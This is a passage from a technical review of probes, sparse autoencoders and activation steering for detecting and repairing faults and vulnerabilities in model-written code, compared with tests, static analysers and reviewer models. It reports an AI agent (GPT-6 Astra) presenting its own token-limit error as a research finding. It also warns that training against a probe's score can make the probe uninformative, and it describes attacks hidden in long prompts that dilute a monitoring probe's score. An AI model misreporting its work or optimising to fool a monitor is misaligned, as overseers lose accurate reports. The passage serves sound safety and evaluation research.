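For each of five types of flaw, the correlation between a head's accuracy and its influence was close to zero (−0.07 to 0.02). The most influential head was never among the 60 most accurate.

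Yan and Yao measured influence only for the 256 most accurate heads, so they could have missed a relationship across all 1,024. Switching off one head at a time also misses cases where another head takes over its function. Still, the result is a clear reason not to choose where to steer by probe accuracy alone.

### Splitting hidden states into features

A single number in a hidden state rarely has one meaning. Models appear to store many more concepts than they have numbers, so each number contributes to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It converts a hidden state into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

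a = f(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂a + b₂

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of features in a that are not zero)

The function f sets values below a learned threshold to zero. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which is lower when the reconstruction is accurate and uses few features. If the hidden state is (3, 4), the autoencoder could rebuild it as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Both are exact, but the second has a lower loss because it uses one feature instead of two. Each feature has its own direction in the hidden state, and researchers can remove that direction or steer along it.

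*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, and found features that included one for bugs in code. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes the original steering experiments as qualitative. Researchers turned features up or down and looked at whether the output changed as they expected. The work showed that such features exist in a large model, but not how many bugs one would catch.

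*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns against naming features after the examples that activate them most. The "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, for example, is usually active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. A "bug" feature with the same problem would raise many false alarms.

Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) measured detection directly in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on features from two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B, to distinguish buggy Java functions from their fixes. The best F1 scores were 0.89 on GitBug-Java, 0.76 on Defects4J and 0.67 on a Java version of HumanEval. Half of the functions were buggy, so flagging every function would also have scored 0.67. The 0.89 was measured on only about 36 functions, the buggy and fixed versions of a fifth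 of GitBug-Java's 90 bugs.

The forests did better than fine-tuned classifiers and methods based on word frequencies. But the researchers didn't compare them with an ordinary probe on the same hidden states, so we can't conclude that splitting the hidden states into features helped. The researchers also cite evidence that sparse autoencoders find features that look interpretable even in models with random weights, and warn that their own features may reflect superficial patterns in the text.

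### Features that predict errors

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) searched all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2b for features that predict whether the model will solve a short Python problem. The best error feature had an F1 of 0.821 and the best correctness feature had an F1 of 0.504, so they concluded that the model has a reliable signal for errors but no reliable signal for correctness.

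The base rates explain this difference. The model solved 29.9% of the problems, so a rule that always predicts failure has an F1 of about 0.82.

| Feature predicts | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of always predicting this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Success | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The precision and recall in the first row imply that the error feature flagged about 98% of the problems that the model went on to solve. The correctness feature improved more on its baseline. Both had an AUROC of about 0.6, so neither would make a good alarm. Tahimic and Cheng also took the hidden state at the end of the prompt, so these features can't reflect faults in the generated code.

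### Steering towards correct code

*Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* (ICML 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a model uses a correctness direction. On MBPP+, adding the direction raised pass@1 (the share of tasks solved at the first attempt) by up to 15.6% for Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B and 11.0% for the 7B version. Subtracting it lowered pass@1 by up to 12.9% and 11.7%, respectively.

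An effect in both directions is much better evidence than damage alone, because almost any large disturbance will break some programs. But these are the largest changes, so a typical setting would have a smaller effect. In the experiments, accurate decoding was also not enough to predict which directions would steer well.

Other attempts did more harm than good. When Tahimic and Cheng steered Gemma-2-2b along the feature most specific to solved problems, they fixed 4.0% of the wrong programs but broke 14.7% of the correct ones. If the model had originally solved 299 of 1,000 problems, steering at these rates would fix about 28 programs and break about 44, leaving about 283 correct. In one of the fixed programs, the original function returned a count of zero for every character in a string, and the steered version counted them correctly.

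They suggest steering only when the error feature predicts a failure. With these rates, steering pays only if more than 78% of the steered programs would have failed:

0.1466 / (0.1466 + 0.0404) = 0.78

The error feature's precision was 70%, so selective steering would still break more programs than it fixed. A stricter cut-off might raise it to 78%, but would flag fewer failing programs for repair.

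Tahimic and Cheng found that removing the same correctness feature broke 83.6% of the programs that had been correct, compared with 19.0% for a control feature. But the model often wrote only comments or nothing at all, so it evidently needs this direction to produce code, which doesn't show that it uses the direction to get the code right. Steering along it also favoured spaces, tabs and comment marks, so the feature may have more to do with the format of an answer than with its logic.

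Miglani and colleagues steered DiffuCoder-7B on 30 tasks. In each case, they added a direction of the same relative strength to the hidden states in every round:

| Direction added | Programs that passed the tests | Programs that compiled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 26 |
| Towards passing programs | 14 | 24 |
| Towards failing programs | 5 | 16 |
| Random | 15 | 22 |
| Reverse of the random one | 14 | 24 |

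Pushing along random directions did little harm, so the large loss in the third row is specific to the probe's direction, and the model's output does depend on something along it. But pushing the opposite way produced no gain. With only 30 tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of one or two programs, but an earlier experiment also found no improvement, with pass@1 falling from 43.3% to 38.8%.

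Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general signal of whether a program is correct is too coarse to repair it. One faulty program needs a different boundary, another a missing update, and another a new algorithm, and the average difference between passing and failing programs doesn't specify which. A choice between two familiar options should be easier to steer. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) reports that simple directions often changed which programming language or library a model used, sometimes even against the prompt, though stronger steering could degrade the output there too.

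### Tracing the computation behind one line

A more specific intervention requires knowing which part of the computation produced a particular fault. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks for that part in Gemma-2-2B-it using transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce what part of a layer does instead of rebuilding its hidden state. For every line of code, it graphs the active features and how strongly each contributes to the others and to the model's output. The graph also includes the part of the computation that the features don't explain.

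They summarised each graph by measurements such as its density and the share of influence from the unexplained part, then trained a classifier based on decision trees to predict from these whether the line was wrong. Its AUROC was 0.80 for Python, 0.72 for C++ and 0.68 for Java, compared with 0.51 to 0.59 for the best confidence-based or similar score in each language. Those scores involve little or no training on labelled lines, however, and the comparison does not include an ordinary probe trained on the same data. GPT-4o supplied the labels, so the classifier learned to predict GPT-4o's judgement rather than test results.

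At a cut-off that caught 95% of the faulty lines, the classifier also flagged 78 to 81% of the correct ones. When it was trained on one programming language and tested on another, its AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.62, which is weak support for the claim that errors look alike inside the model whatever the language. Building a graph for each line also takes far more computation than running a linear probe.

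In the most interesting result, He and colleagues traced a single bug to one feature in the model's middle layers and fixed it by setting that feature to zero. The model was writing a binary search, which finds where a value belongs in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range between `low` and `high`. It wrote `high = mid` where this version needs `high = mid - 1`. If the list contains only 5 and the target is 3, `low`, `high` and `mid` all stay at 0 and the loop never ends. With the feature set to zero, the model wrote the correct line and finished a working function.

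They mention other successful corrections, made by strengthening features that were too weak, but give no success rate. Without one, we can't tell whether this method repairs most faults or whether the binary search was a lucky case.

### Steering towards secure code

Steering may work better for security flaws, because many vulnerabilities of one type have similar fixes. Yu and colleagues applied their probes for nine types of flaw to the hidden state at each token. When a probe detects a risk, the method adds a correction for that type of flaw. The corrections get weaker as the program gets longer.

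They measured security with CodeQL, a static analyser, and whether the code worked with HumanEval. Without steering, 76.8% of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's programs were secure by CodeQL's measure. The best steering variant raised this to 85.7%, and HumanEval pass@1 rose from 79.9% to 81.2%. The abstract's HumanEval gain of 2.1 points comes from other variants, which improved security less. Security improved much less for the other two models, by at most 1.2 points for the 3B version and 0.7 points for the 14B.

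With one type of correction on the 7B model, both refinements helped preserve the HumanEval score. Removing the condition lowered it from 82.0% to 77.0%. Keeping the corrections at full strength lowered it to 69.6%, although security rose slightly. HumanEval uses different tasks from the security test, so these scores don't measure whether steering broke the security-sensitive programs.

Yu and colleagues also reversed the corrections to try to make code less secure. For two of the four variants on the 7B model, security rose instead, in one case from 76.8% to 80.4%. They applied the reversed corrections unconditionally and for all nine flaws at once, so the corrections might have cancelled each other out. Even so, a gain from both the original and the reversed corrections is hard to reconcile with a direction that simply represents security.

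*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler method and a better test. The researchers showed a model a secure and an insecure version of the same code as options A and B, and recorded the hidden state after each answer. They took the average difference between the hidden states for secure and insecure answers as a single direction, and 50 Python examples were enough to find it. They then added this direction at a single layer while the model wrote code.

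The evaluation used CodeGuard+, a set of 91 prompts in Python, C and C++ with unit tests. Two static analysers, CodeQL and Sonar's, checked the programs for security. The table gives the share of programs that worked, and the share that both worked and passed the security check.

| Model | Works, unsteered | Works, steered | Works and secure, steered in reverse | Works and secure, unsteered | Works and secure, steered |
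|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9% | 53.1% | 31.6% | 33.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9% | 78.8% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 52.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.2% | 76.5% | 37.1% | 44.2% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | 80.3% | 84.4% | 47.3% | 52.8% | 60.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 68.1% | 65.7% | 42.9% | 42.1% | 48.2% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 73.0% | 72.9% | 42.2% | 45.5% | 46.4% |

All six models produced secure, working code more often, by 0.9 to 7.5 percentage points. Only CodeLlama produced noticeably less working code. Reversing the direction clearly worsened results for Mistral, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder2, but not for Llama 3.1 or CodeLlama. On CWEval, which covers five programming languages, the same Python direction improved results by 1.1 to 3.3 points for the four models tested.

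Counting only programs that are both working and secure avoids giving credit for programs that pass the security check because they contain no code. Wendlinger and colleagues also tried adding a comment that stressed security to the start of the code. With this comment, 82% of StarCoder2's programs passed the security check, up from 61%, but only 20% worked. The model had often written only comments, which contain no vulnerabilities.

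Yan and Yao obtained the largest reductions. They steered with two directions at once, one from vulnerable to secure programs and one from incorrect to correct programs. They applied the first to the heads that most influence security and the second to the heads that most influence correctness. The table averages their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over five types of flaw. The combined score is the share of correct programs multiplied by the share of secure ones.

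| Method | Vulnerable programs | Correct programs | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security direction, most accurate heads | −8.8 points | +6.0 points | +9.8 points |
| Security direction, most influential heads | −20.8 | −6.1 | +9.8 |
| Both directions, most influential heads | −26.1 | +7.5 | +25.5 |
| Security hints in the prompt | −25.0 | −17.6 | +1.1 |

Choosing heads by influence removed more than twice as many vulnerabilities as choosing them by accuracy, but it lost so many correct programs that the combined score was no better. The correctness direction did raise the combined score. Security hints in the prompt removed almost as many vulnerabilities as the best method, but they also lost many correct programs.

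The averages combine very different results for each flaw. For unsafe deserialization, where a program loads data in a format that can run an attacker's code, the share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.7% to zero and correctness rose from 58.8% to 94.1%. For path traversal, the share of vulnerable programs fell by only 2.9 points, and correctness dropped by 11.5 points. In the training pairs for deserialization, the secure version usually replaced one unsafe function with a safe one, while the path traversal pairs had no such common fix. Five types of flaw are too few to establish a pattern, but these results fit the idea that a single direction works when the same repair fixes most cases of a flaw.

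Some of these gains may be smaller in practice. Yan and Yao used only 51 to 70 questions per flaw and chose the steering strength on those same questions. With settings chosen on separate data, the steered model still beat the unsteered one for four of the five flaws. More seriously, CodeQL both labelled the programs that defined the security direction and graded the result, so the direction may lead partly towards code that CodeQL doesn't flag. GPT-4.1 judged correctness, but for the three flaws that had unit tests, the tests agreed with it on whether correctness rose or fell.

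### What a successful steer proves

Successful steering shows that moving the hidden states along a direction changes how often the output has some property, but not that the model had recognized a defect in the program it was writing. Suppose steering along a direction makes a model add a check to every function that handles user input. Vulnerabilities would fall even if the hidden states contained no information about which functions lacked a check.

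Showing that the model recognises defects would require a more specific experiment. Coding agents sometimes reread a file they have just edited and correct a mistake. Researchers could collect such cases, remove the probe's direction from the hidden states while the agent rereads the file, and count how many corrections it still makes. If the agent stopped correcting faulty files but still handled sound ones as before, that would show that it uses the information along that direction to help find mistakes. The experiment would also need a control showing that removing random directions does not affect the corrections.

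A failed attempt to steer the model also proves little. Later layers can compensate for the change, the researchers may have picked the wrong layer or strength, and a model could use a verdict to decide whether to revise a program even if the verdict doesn't specify how. Miglani and colleagues also added random noise to DiffuCoder's hidden states and found that the probe lost accuracy while the model solved about as many tasks as before. The model can evidently write working code even when this probe no longer classifies it accurately, but a more robust version of the same information may exist elsewhere in the model.

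### Training on the probe's score

Steering changes a model only while it runs. A developer could instead use the probe's score as a reward in training, reinforcing the behaviour that produces programs with low risk scores. Unlike a reward based on tests, this would work for programs without tests, and perhaps for individual lines.

Many training methods generate several attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones, so the relevant figure is the within-task AUROC. For Qwen2.5-Coder it is 0.677, which means that the probe would rank a failed attempt above a successful one at the same task nearly a third of the time. Ranking by the model's own confidence would produce slightly fewer mistakes.

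The coding studies described so far use probe scores to flag, choose or steer programs, but none trains a model on the score. The closest results come from weaker kinds of optimisation. Ribeiro and Devanbu chose each model's top-ranked attempt, which helped some models and hurt others. Miglani and colleagues trained a steering direction to make correct reference solutions more probable. With that direction, DiffuCoder passed the tests on 5 of 30 tasks instead of 15, and only 9 of its programs compiled.

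Optimising a model against a detector can make the detector uninformative, so a developer who trains on a probe's score needs other evidence that the code has improved. Suppose that during training the share of programs the probe flags falls from 20% to 5%, while the share that fail their tests falls from 20% to 19% (the figures are invented). A developer who looked only at the probe would conclude that defects had fallen by three quarters, even though programs were failing their tests almost as often as before.

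A held-out probe is one the developer keeps out of the model's training entirely. The developer should train it on different programs, and preferably on a different layer and with labels from another source, so that it doesn't simply repeat the first probe's mistakes. The developer must not use it to compute rewards, choose between training runs or decide when to stop. After any such use, its score is no longer independent evidence, and the developer needs a new held-out probe.

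Even a probe held out of training can give misleading results, because training changes the hidden states it was built to read. If it flags less code after training, the model may be writing fewer defects, or the probe may no longer fit the model. To find out which, the developer has to collect new programs from the trained model, label them by testing and carefully reading them, and measure the probe's recall and false positive rate again.

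## Combining the check with tests, static analysers and reviewers

Most teams already test their code and scan it with a static analyser, and many also have a language model review it. A probe takes very little compute to run, but if it flags only defects that these checks would find anyway, it adds nothing except false alarms. Its value depends on how well it detects the defects they miss.

| Check | Tends to miss | Extra cost | Delay | False alarms |
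|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Faults on untested inputs, most vulnerabilities | Writing and running them | Seconds to hours | Few, mostly from faulty tests |
| Static analyser | Wrong logic in normal-looking code | Little | Seconds to minutes | Under 10% of alarms in well-kept tools |
| Token probabilities | Confident mistakes | Almost none | None | Many, unless the cut-off is strict |
| Stated confidence | Confident mistakes | One short answer | Seconds | Depend on the wording of the question |
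| Comparing ten programs | Mistakes that all ten share | Nine more programs | Minutes | None about the group, some about a single program |
| The author's own review | Problems outside what it checks | One more reading | Seconds to minutes | Vary by model |
| Separate reviewer model | Faults that depend on the rest of the project | 1 to 6 cents per function in one detector | 2 to 9 minutes in the same detector | 4 to 16% of sound short programs |
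| Probe | Faults unlike those in its training data | Almost none | None to about a second | Depend on the cut-off |

### Tests and static analysers

A failing test is very useful for detecting defects because it gives the developer an input and a wrong output, but a passing test is less informative. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* reused programs from an earlier study and found that the released code for one benchmark never called its assertions, the lines that compare a program's output with the right answer, so wrong programs could pass as easily as right ones. The paper rechecked the programs with the strongest public tests available, but counterexamples still exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed.

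A probe could in principle catch such defects, but if its labels came from the same tests, it would have learned to classify all 79 programs as correct.

Static analysers look for known patterns, such as a database query joined together from user input, and can point to the line. But they have no basis for flagging `range(1, len(numbers), 2)`, which is correct if the request was for the odd positions and a bug if it was for something else. A probe that reads the request and the code together could add the most on bugs like this, and the least on patterns that an analyser already covers.

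### The model's confidence

Checking token probabilities takes as little compute as running a probe and needs no training data. Miglani and colleagues found that token probabilities can rank attempts about as well as a probe does when one model writes all of them. Klassert's probe beat the best of six methods for adjusting a model's confidence by less than three percentage points. Some companies that keep their weights private still let customers see token probabilities, so more people can use them than can use a probe. A team should try token probabilities before building a probe.

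### Comparing several programs

Suppose the model answers the odd-numbers request a second time and starts the loop at 0. For the list 3, 4, 5, 9, one program returns 9 and the other returns 8. At least one program must be wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the right answer.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this observation into a measure. Let E be the chance that a program the model writes for a task gives the wrong output on a random input, and let I, the incoherence, be the chance that two such programs give different outputs. Two programs can disagree only if at least one is wrong, so

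I ≤ P(first is wrong) + P(second is wrong) = 2E

Any disagreement between the programs therefore proves that the model makes errors on the task. Across 16 models from 2025 or earlier, with ten programs per task and 1,000 generated inputs, disagreement revealed 69% of the tasks with errors in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. Generating more programs reveals more of these tasks, but each program takes as much compute as the last. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

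| Programs per task | Cost per MBPP task | Tasks with errors detected, MBPP | Tasks with errors detected, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 cents | 40% | 33% |
| 5 | 1.0 cents | 64% | 58% |
| 10 | 2.1 cents | 72% | 70% |
| 50 | 10.3 cents | 81% | 82% |

Valentin and colleagues' claim that the method never gives a false positive holds only if every input has exactly one right output. Real requests are often looser than this. Two correct programs can disagree if the request asks for any valid route between two cities or doesn't say what to do with an empty list. The alarm also applies to the whole group of programs, so if nine agree and one differs, the program the team wants to use may well be correct.

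Comparing programs' outputs can't detect a mistake that all the programs share. On MBPP tasks where the ten programs never disagreed, they still gave wrong outputs 19% of the time on average, compared with 30% over all tasks. A probe that caught these consistent mistakes would be useful, but Valentin and colleagues did not test one. A probe is also clearly cheaper for coding agents, since comparing ten attempts means paying for ten complete runs.

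### When the author checks its own work

Agents sometimes write programs that run without supervision, along with checks that should call the agent back if something goes wrong. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) tested whether such checks work in *Blind to What They Can Fix*. In one experiment, OpenAI's agent Codex wrote a program to play Seaquest, an arcade game in which a submarine rescues divers. The program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. Then the researchers changed the game so that divers swam away. The submarine never reached a diver again, so the check had nothing to test and raised no alarm when rescues fell to zero.

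Cao and colleagues counted a failure whenever a change reduced a program's performance by more than half. Codex's checks missed 52% of failures in Seaquest, 55% in another arcade game, 64% in a server capacity management task, and 89% in a task that involved compiling daily reports from several apps. They caught every failure in the fifth task, a survival game, but there were only eight.

Codex could fix most of the failures its checks missed. When the researchers called it back without saying what had changed, it repaired 69 of 77 missed failures in Seaquest and all 92 in the server and report tasks. It could also recognise failures from the records, judging the program to be failing in 94% of the failing Seaquest episodes and only 9% of those with harmless changes.

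Adding a paragraph to the instructions telling Codex that only a broken check would call it back cut the share of failures missed by newly written programs from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to zero in the report task. Three open-weight models given the same paragraph still missed 84 to 100% in the report task. When the researchers asked for broad coverage by telling Codex to record every kind of object and the range of every number, its monitors caught every failure but also raised alarms in 99.8% of normal episodes.

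These were checks on running programs, not reviews of code, and five of the changes to Seaquest produced nearly two thirds of its failures. Still, the results suggest that even a crude probe might be useful if the model can find a fault once prompted to check. The experiment included an alarm cruder than any probe, which went off when a program's success count fell below half its usual level. It missed only 7 to 9% of failures in the three tasks where it worked well.

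Models can also be biased towards their own output when they judge its quality, which is a problem for self-review. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse.

A model can also misread the evidence of its own mistake. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about what those models could do.

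### A separate reviewer model

On short programs, reviewer models do better than any probe described so far. After *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* corrected the labels, its six reviewer models accepted 1.0% of the faulty programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. At the same 3.7% false positive rate, a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 would catch only about half of the defects, assuming its scores are normally distributed for both faulty and correct programs.

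A reviewer can also explain a rejection, which a probe cannot do. When the six models had to explain each rejection and suggest a fix, they rejected 5.9% of the correct programs. But when they rejected a faulty program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests, and other models judged that 99.5% of the explanations identified the right fault. The extra false alarms may be acceptable, because a developer can check an explanation much faster than a bare score.

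Not every model is this careful. The same paper cites a test in which twelve models reviewed hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones, depending on the model.

Finding bugs in a large project is harder than judging a short program with one planted fault. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Proactive Bug Fixing without Issue Reports* by Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), agents received the files that contained a bug, but no description of it. The median project in the simpler version of the test had 193,000 lines, and the real fix changed 12 lines. Most agents struggled to find and repair the recorded bugs. Anthropic's reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents.

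Reviews by models don't necessarily make human reviewers better at finding serious bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers worked with reviews written by a language model. The reviews helped them find additional minor issues but not additional serious ones, and didn't save them time.

A model's verdict on whether an isolated function has a security flaw remains unreliable. GPT-5.2 flagged both the vulnerable and the corrected version in most of Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs. An agent that can run the code can do better by demonstrating the bug. In *WitnessGym*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a Java project, the location of a bug and a description of its type, and asked for a test that exposes the bug. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, succeeded in 68.9% of cases. The full evaluation of 15,600 cases cost about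 $8,700, or roughly 56 cents per case.

A test that exposes the bug confirms the alarm. Failure to produce one doesn't show that the code is correct, since even the best agent failed on nearly a third of real bugs. Models have improved since GPT-5.4, so the success rate is probably higher now.

Reviewer models now catch more of the bugs that probes were meant to catch. If a team can have a good reviewer read every change, a probe adds little on simple bugs. It could still help decide which changes to investigate at length, for example by trying to build a test. It might also catch some of the harder bugs that reviewers miss, but the results so far come mostly from short programs and don't show this.

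### Sorting changes by risk at Meta

Meta already uses a risk score to decide how to review a change, though the score does not come from hidden states. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that merges some changes without waiting for a human reviewer. A change must be of an eligible type and have a low enough risk score. A language model then reviews it and must put every part in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least eight out of ten, before the change goes through automatic checks. Riskier changes go to human reviewers.

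By default, only the safest 5% of changes written by people qualify, compared with the safest 50% of changes that Meta's coding agent makes from approved sets of instructions. Each set must first go 60 days without causing a production incident, and Meta permanently blocks some that have caused one.

Meta's RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Developers reverted these changes a third as often as others, and they caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But Meta chose them because they looked safe, so they would probably have caused fewer incidents under human review too. A fair test would send a random share of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the results.

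Adams and colleagues describe a setting for the score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Under the bell-curve assumption, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.86, which is in the range of the better probes. A score in that range can therefore be useful if the process doesn't rely on it alone.

### Working through 1,000 changes

Suppose 100 of a team's 1,000 code changes are defective. A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 scores all 1,000, a more expensive reviewer model reads those with the highest scores, and a person checks the changes the reviewer model flags. At a false positive rate of 10%, the probe selects 160 changes, 70 of them defective.

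Assume the reviewer catches 60% of the defective changes it reads and wrongly flags 6% of the sound ones. The 6% is close to the measured rate for reviews with explanations. The 60% is a guess, set well below the 99% for short programs because real changes are harder to judge. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the probe's, it flags 42 of the 70 defective changes and about 5 of the 90 sound ones.

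| Changes the reviewer reads | Reviews | Defects found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 54 | 53% |
| 160 at random | 160 | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| The riskiest 160 | 160 | 42 | 5 | 89% |
| The riskier half | 500 | 57 | 24 | 70% |

Using the probe first brings the alarms almost to Google's 90% limit with less than a sixth of the reviews. However, it misses 18 defects that the reviewer would have found, or one for every 47 reviews avoided. At a dollar per review, the team saves $47 for each missed defect, plus the time people would have spent on two or three false alarms, but a bug that reaches users usually costs more than that.

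Skipping review only for the half that the probe rates safer is a better tradeoff. That half contains about 5 of the 100 defects, and the reviewer would have found 3 of them, so the team avoids more than 160 reviews for each defect that review would have caught. Meta's system is similar in that it spends less effort on the safest changes instead of reviewing only the riskiest.

An AUROC of 0.90 is optimistic. At 0.65, the AUROC on some of the more realistic tasks, the probe would select only 23 defective changes, and the reviewer would find 14 of them.

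### Why shared errors lower the gain

The 89% precision holds only if the reviewer is no more likely to flag a sound change that the probe has selected than any other. But both might react to unusual style, and then they would tend to flag the same sound changes. If the probe selects half of the 54 sound changes that the reviewer would flag, the person sees 42 real defects and 27 false alarms, and precision drops to 61%. If it selects all 54, precision drops to 44%, which is worse than without the probe.

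Shared misses matter in a different arrangement, where a reviewer already reads every change and the probe decides which of the changes it approved should get a second, deeper review. Let p be the share of defects that the probe catches and q the share that the reviewer catches. Then

share caught only by the probe = p(1 − q) − c

c = share caught by both − p × q

If the two checks are independent, c is zero, and with p = 0.7 and q = 0.6 the probe would catch 28 of the 40 defects that the reviewer missed. If instead the probe catches every defect the reviewer does, c is 0.18 and the probe would catch only 10 of those 40.

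The probe would also select about 85 of the 846 sound changes that the reviewer had approved, so in the independent case the team would do 113 second reviews. If each second review has a 50% chance of finding a defect that is present, the team would find 14 more defects. With the greatest overlap, it would do 95 second reviews and find 5 more. Second reviews of 95 approved changes chosen at random would find 2.

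The probe and the reviewer probably catch some of the same defects, since large faults are easier for both to detect. The overlap may be greater if the probe reads the hidden states of the model that does the reviewing. Using a reviewer from another company could reduce the overlap, and so could running the code, because a failing test doesn't depend on how the code looks. A team can measure the overlap by collecting defective code that its reviewer approved and checking how high the probe ranks it. This result is more useful than the probe's overall AUROC for deciding whether to keep the probe.

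### Running probes on a live model

Google DeepMind uses probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Code defects may be much harder to detect, but some of the engineering problems are the same. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as monitoring with a language model.

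In the combined system, the probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and a language model judges the requests in between. Together with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the probe made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty is large. For code, the reviewer should also check code with the highest scores, because a developer needs an explanation as well as a score.

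Text length caused the most trouble. A simple probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% of those hidden in very long ones, because averaging dilutes the evidence. Ten suspicious tokens are a tenth of a 100-token prompt but only one part in 90,000 of a 900,000-token prompt.

Taking the highest score anywhere in the text avoids this but gives a long text more chances to raise a false alarm. If each stretch of text has a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising one, a text with 100 stretches has a 1% chance of a false alarm and a text with 10,000 stretches has a 63% chance. One probe that Kramár and colleagues built this way flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. For further tests, they chose a design that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

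A probe for code would have the same problem when applied to whole files or agent runs instead of benchmark functions. Its designer should test it on long inputs even if all the training examples are short. Kramár and colleagues trained one probe on long prompts, but this cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

In Kramár and colleagues' results, the false positive rate also depends heavily on what counts as harmless. The probe they chose flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests but 6.7% of harmless questions about security. They set its cut-off by giving each kind of mistake a weight, with 50 for flagging an ordinary request, 5 for missing an attack and 2 for flagging a harmless security question. A team with a code probe could do the same, giving a heavy weight to false alarms on routine changes and a light one to false alarms on login or payment code, where developers may not mind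 an extra review.

The software that serves the model also has to pass the hidden states to the probe, which the fast library in Klassert's experiments could not do. Storing hidden states is practical only in small amounts. One hidden state of 4,096 numbers takes up about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number, but saving the hidden states from every layer of a 32-layer model for a 36,000-token agent run would take more than 9 gigabytes. A team should store only the few that its probe reads.

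### After a model update

A probe that reads the generator's hidden states has to be retrained whenever the generator changes. A probe on a fixed open-weight reviewer can still run without retraining, but its scores may shift if the new generator writes code in a different style.

Even a small shift in the probe's scores matters. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 changes are defective, and the cut-off flags 70% of those and 10% of the sound ones. If an update raises all scores by half a standard deviation, the probe flags 22% of sound changes, and false alarms per 1,000 changes rise from 90 to about 195. If the update lowers all scores by the same amount, the probe catches only 51% of the defects. Total alarms then fall from 160 to 85, which could easily look like an improvement in the code.

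An update can also make the probe less useful without affecting its scores. If the new model writes 50 defects per 1,000 changes instead of 100, the share of alarms that are correct falls from 44% to 27% at the same cut-off.

After each model update, the team should collect and label changes from the new model, retrain the probe if necessary and choose a new cut-off. If the cut-off is set to give a 10% false positive rate on 200 defect-free changes, the true rate could be about four percentage points higher or lower. With 1,000 defect-free changes, this margin falls to about two points. Until the labels are ready, the team can record the scores without showing them to anyone and rely on its other checks.

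### Logging what the check missed

Investigating an alarm leaves a record, but a defect the check misses leaves none. To find these misses, the team has to save the score of every change, along with the versions of the model and probe, and look the score up when a bug appears later. These bugs are a biased sample, since they include only the ones somebody noticed.

Randomly checking unflagged changes gives a fairer estimate of recall but takes a lot of reading. In the example with 1,000 changes, the probe leaves 840 unflagged, 30 of them defective. If people carefully read 200 of the 840, they should find about 7 defects. From that sample, they could estimate only that the probe missed about 12 to 60 defects, which puts its recall between 54 and 85%. A team needs several months of such checks to tell whether recall has slipped.

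The system should also log the alarms it suppresses. The company GA technologies does this with Kleene, an AI reviewer that reads a developer's changes before any person does. According to *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, Kleene drops an issue unless it could cause a production fault or future maintenance work, affects other people who write similar code, and has a justification that would persuade the developer. Kleene records what it drops, so the company could later check whether any of those issues were real.

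### The cost of needless interventions

False alarms can lead to harmful edits as well as interruptions. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, reviewers sometimes rejected a correct program and then proposed an edit that broke it. An agent that receives an alarm from a probe should therefore have to demonstrate the fault, ideally with a failing test, before it changes the code.

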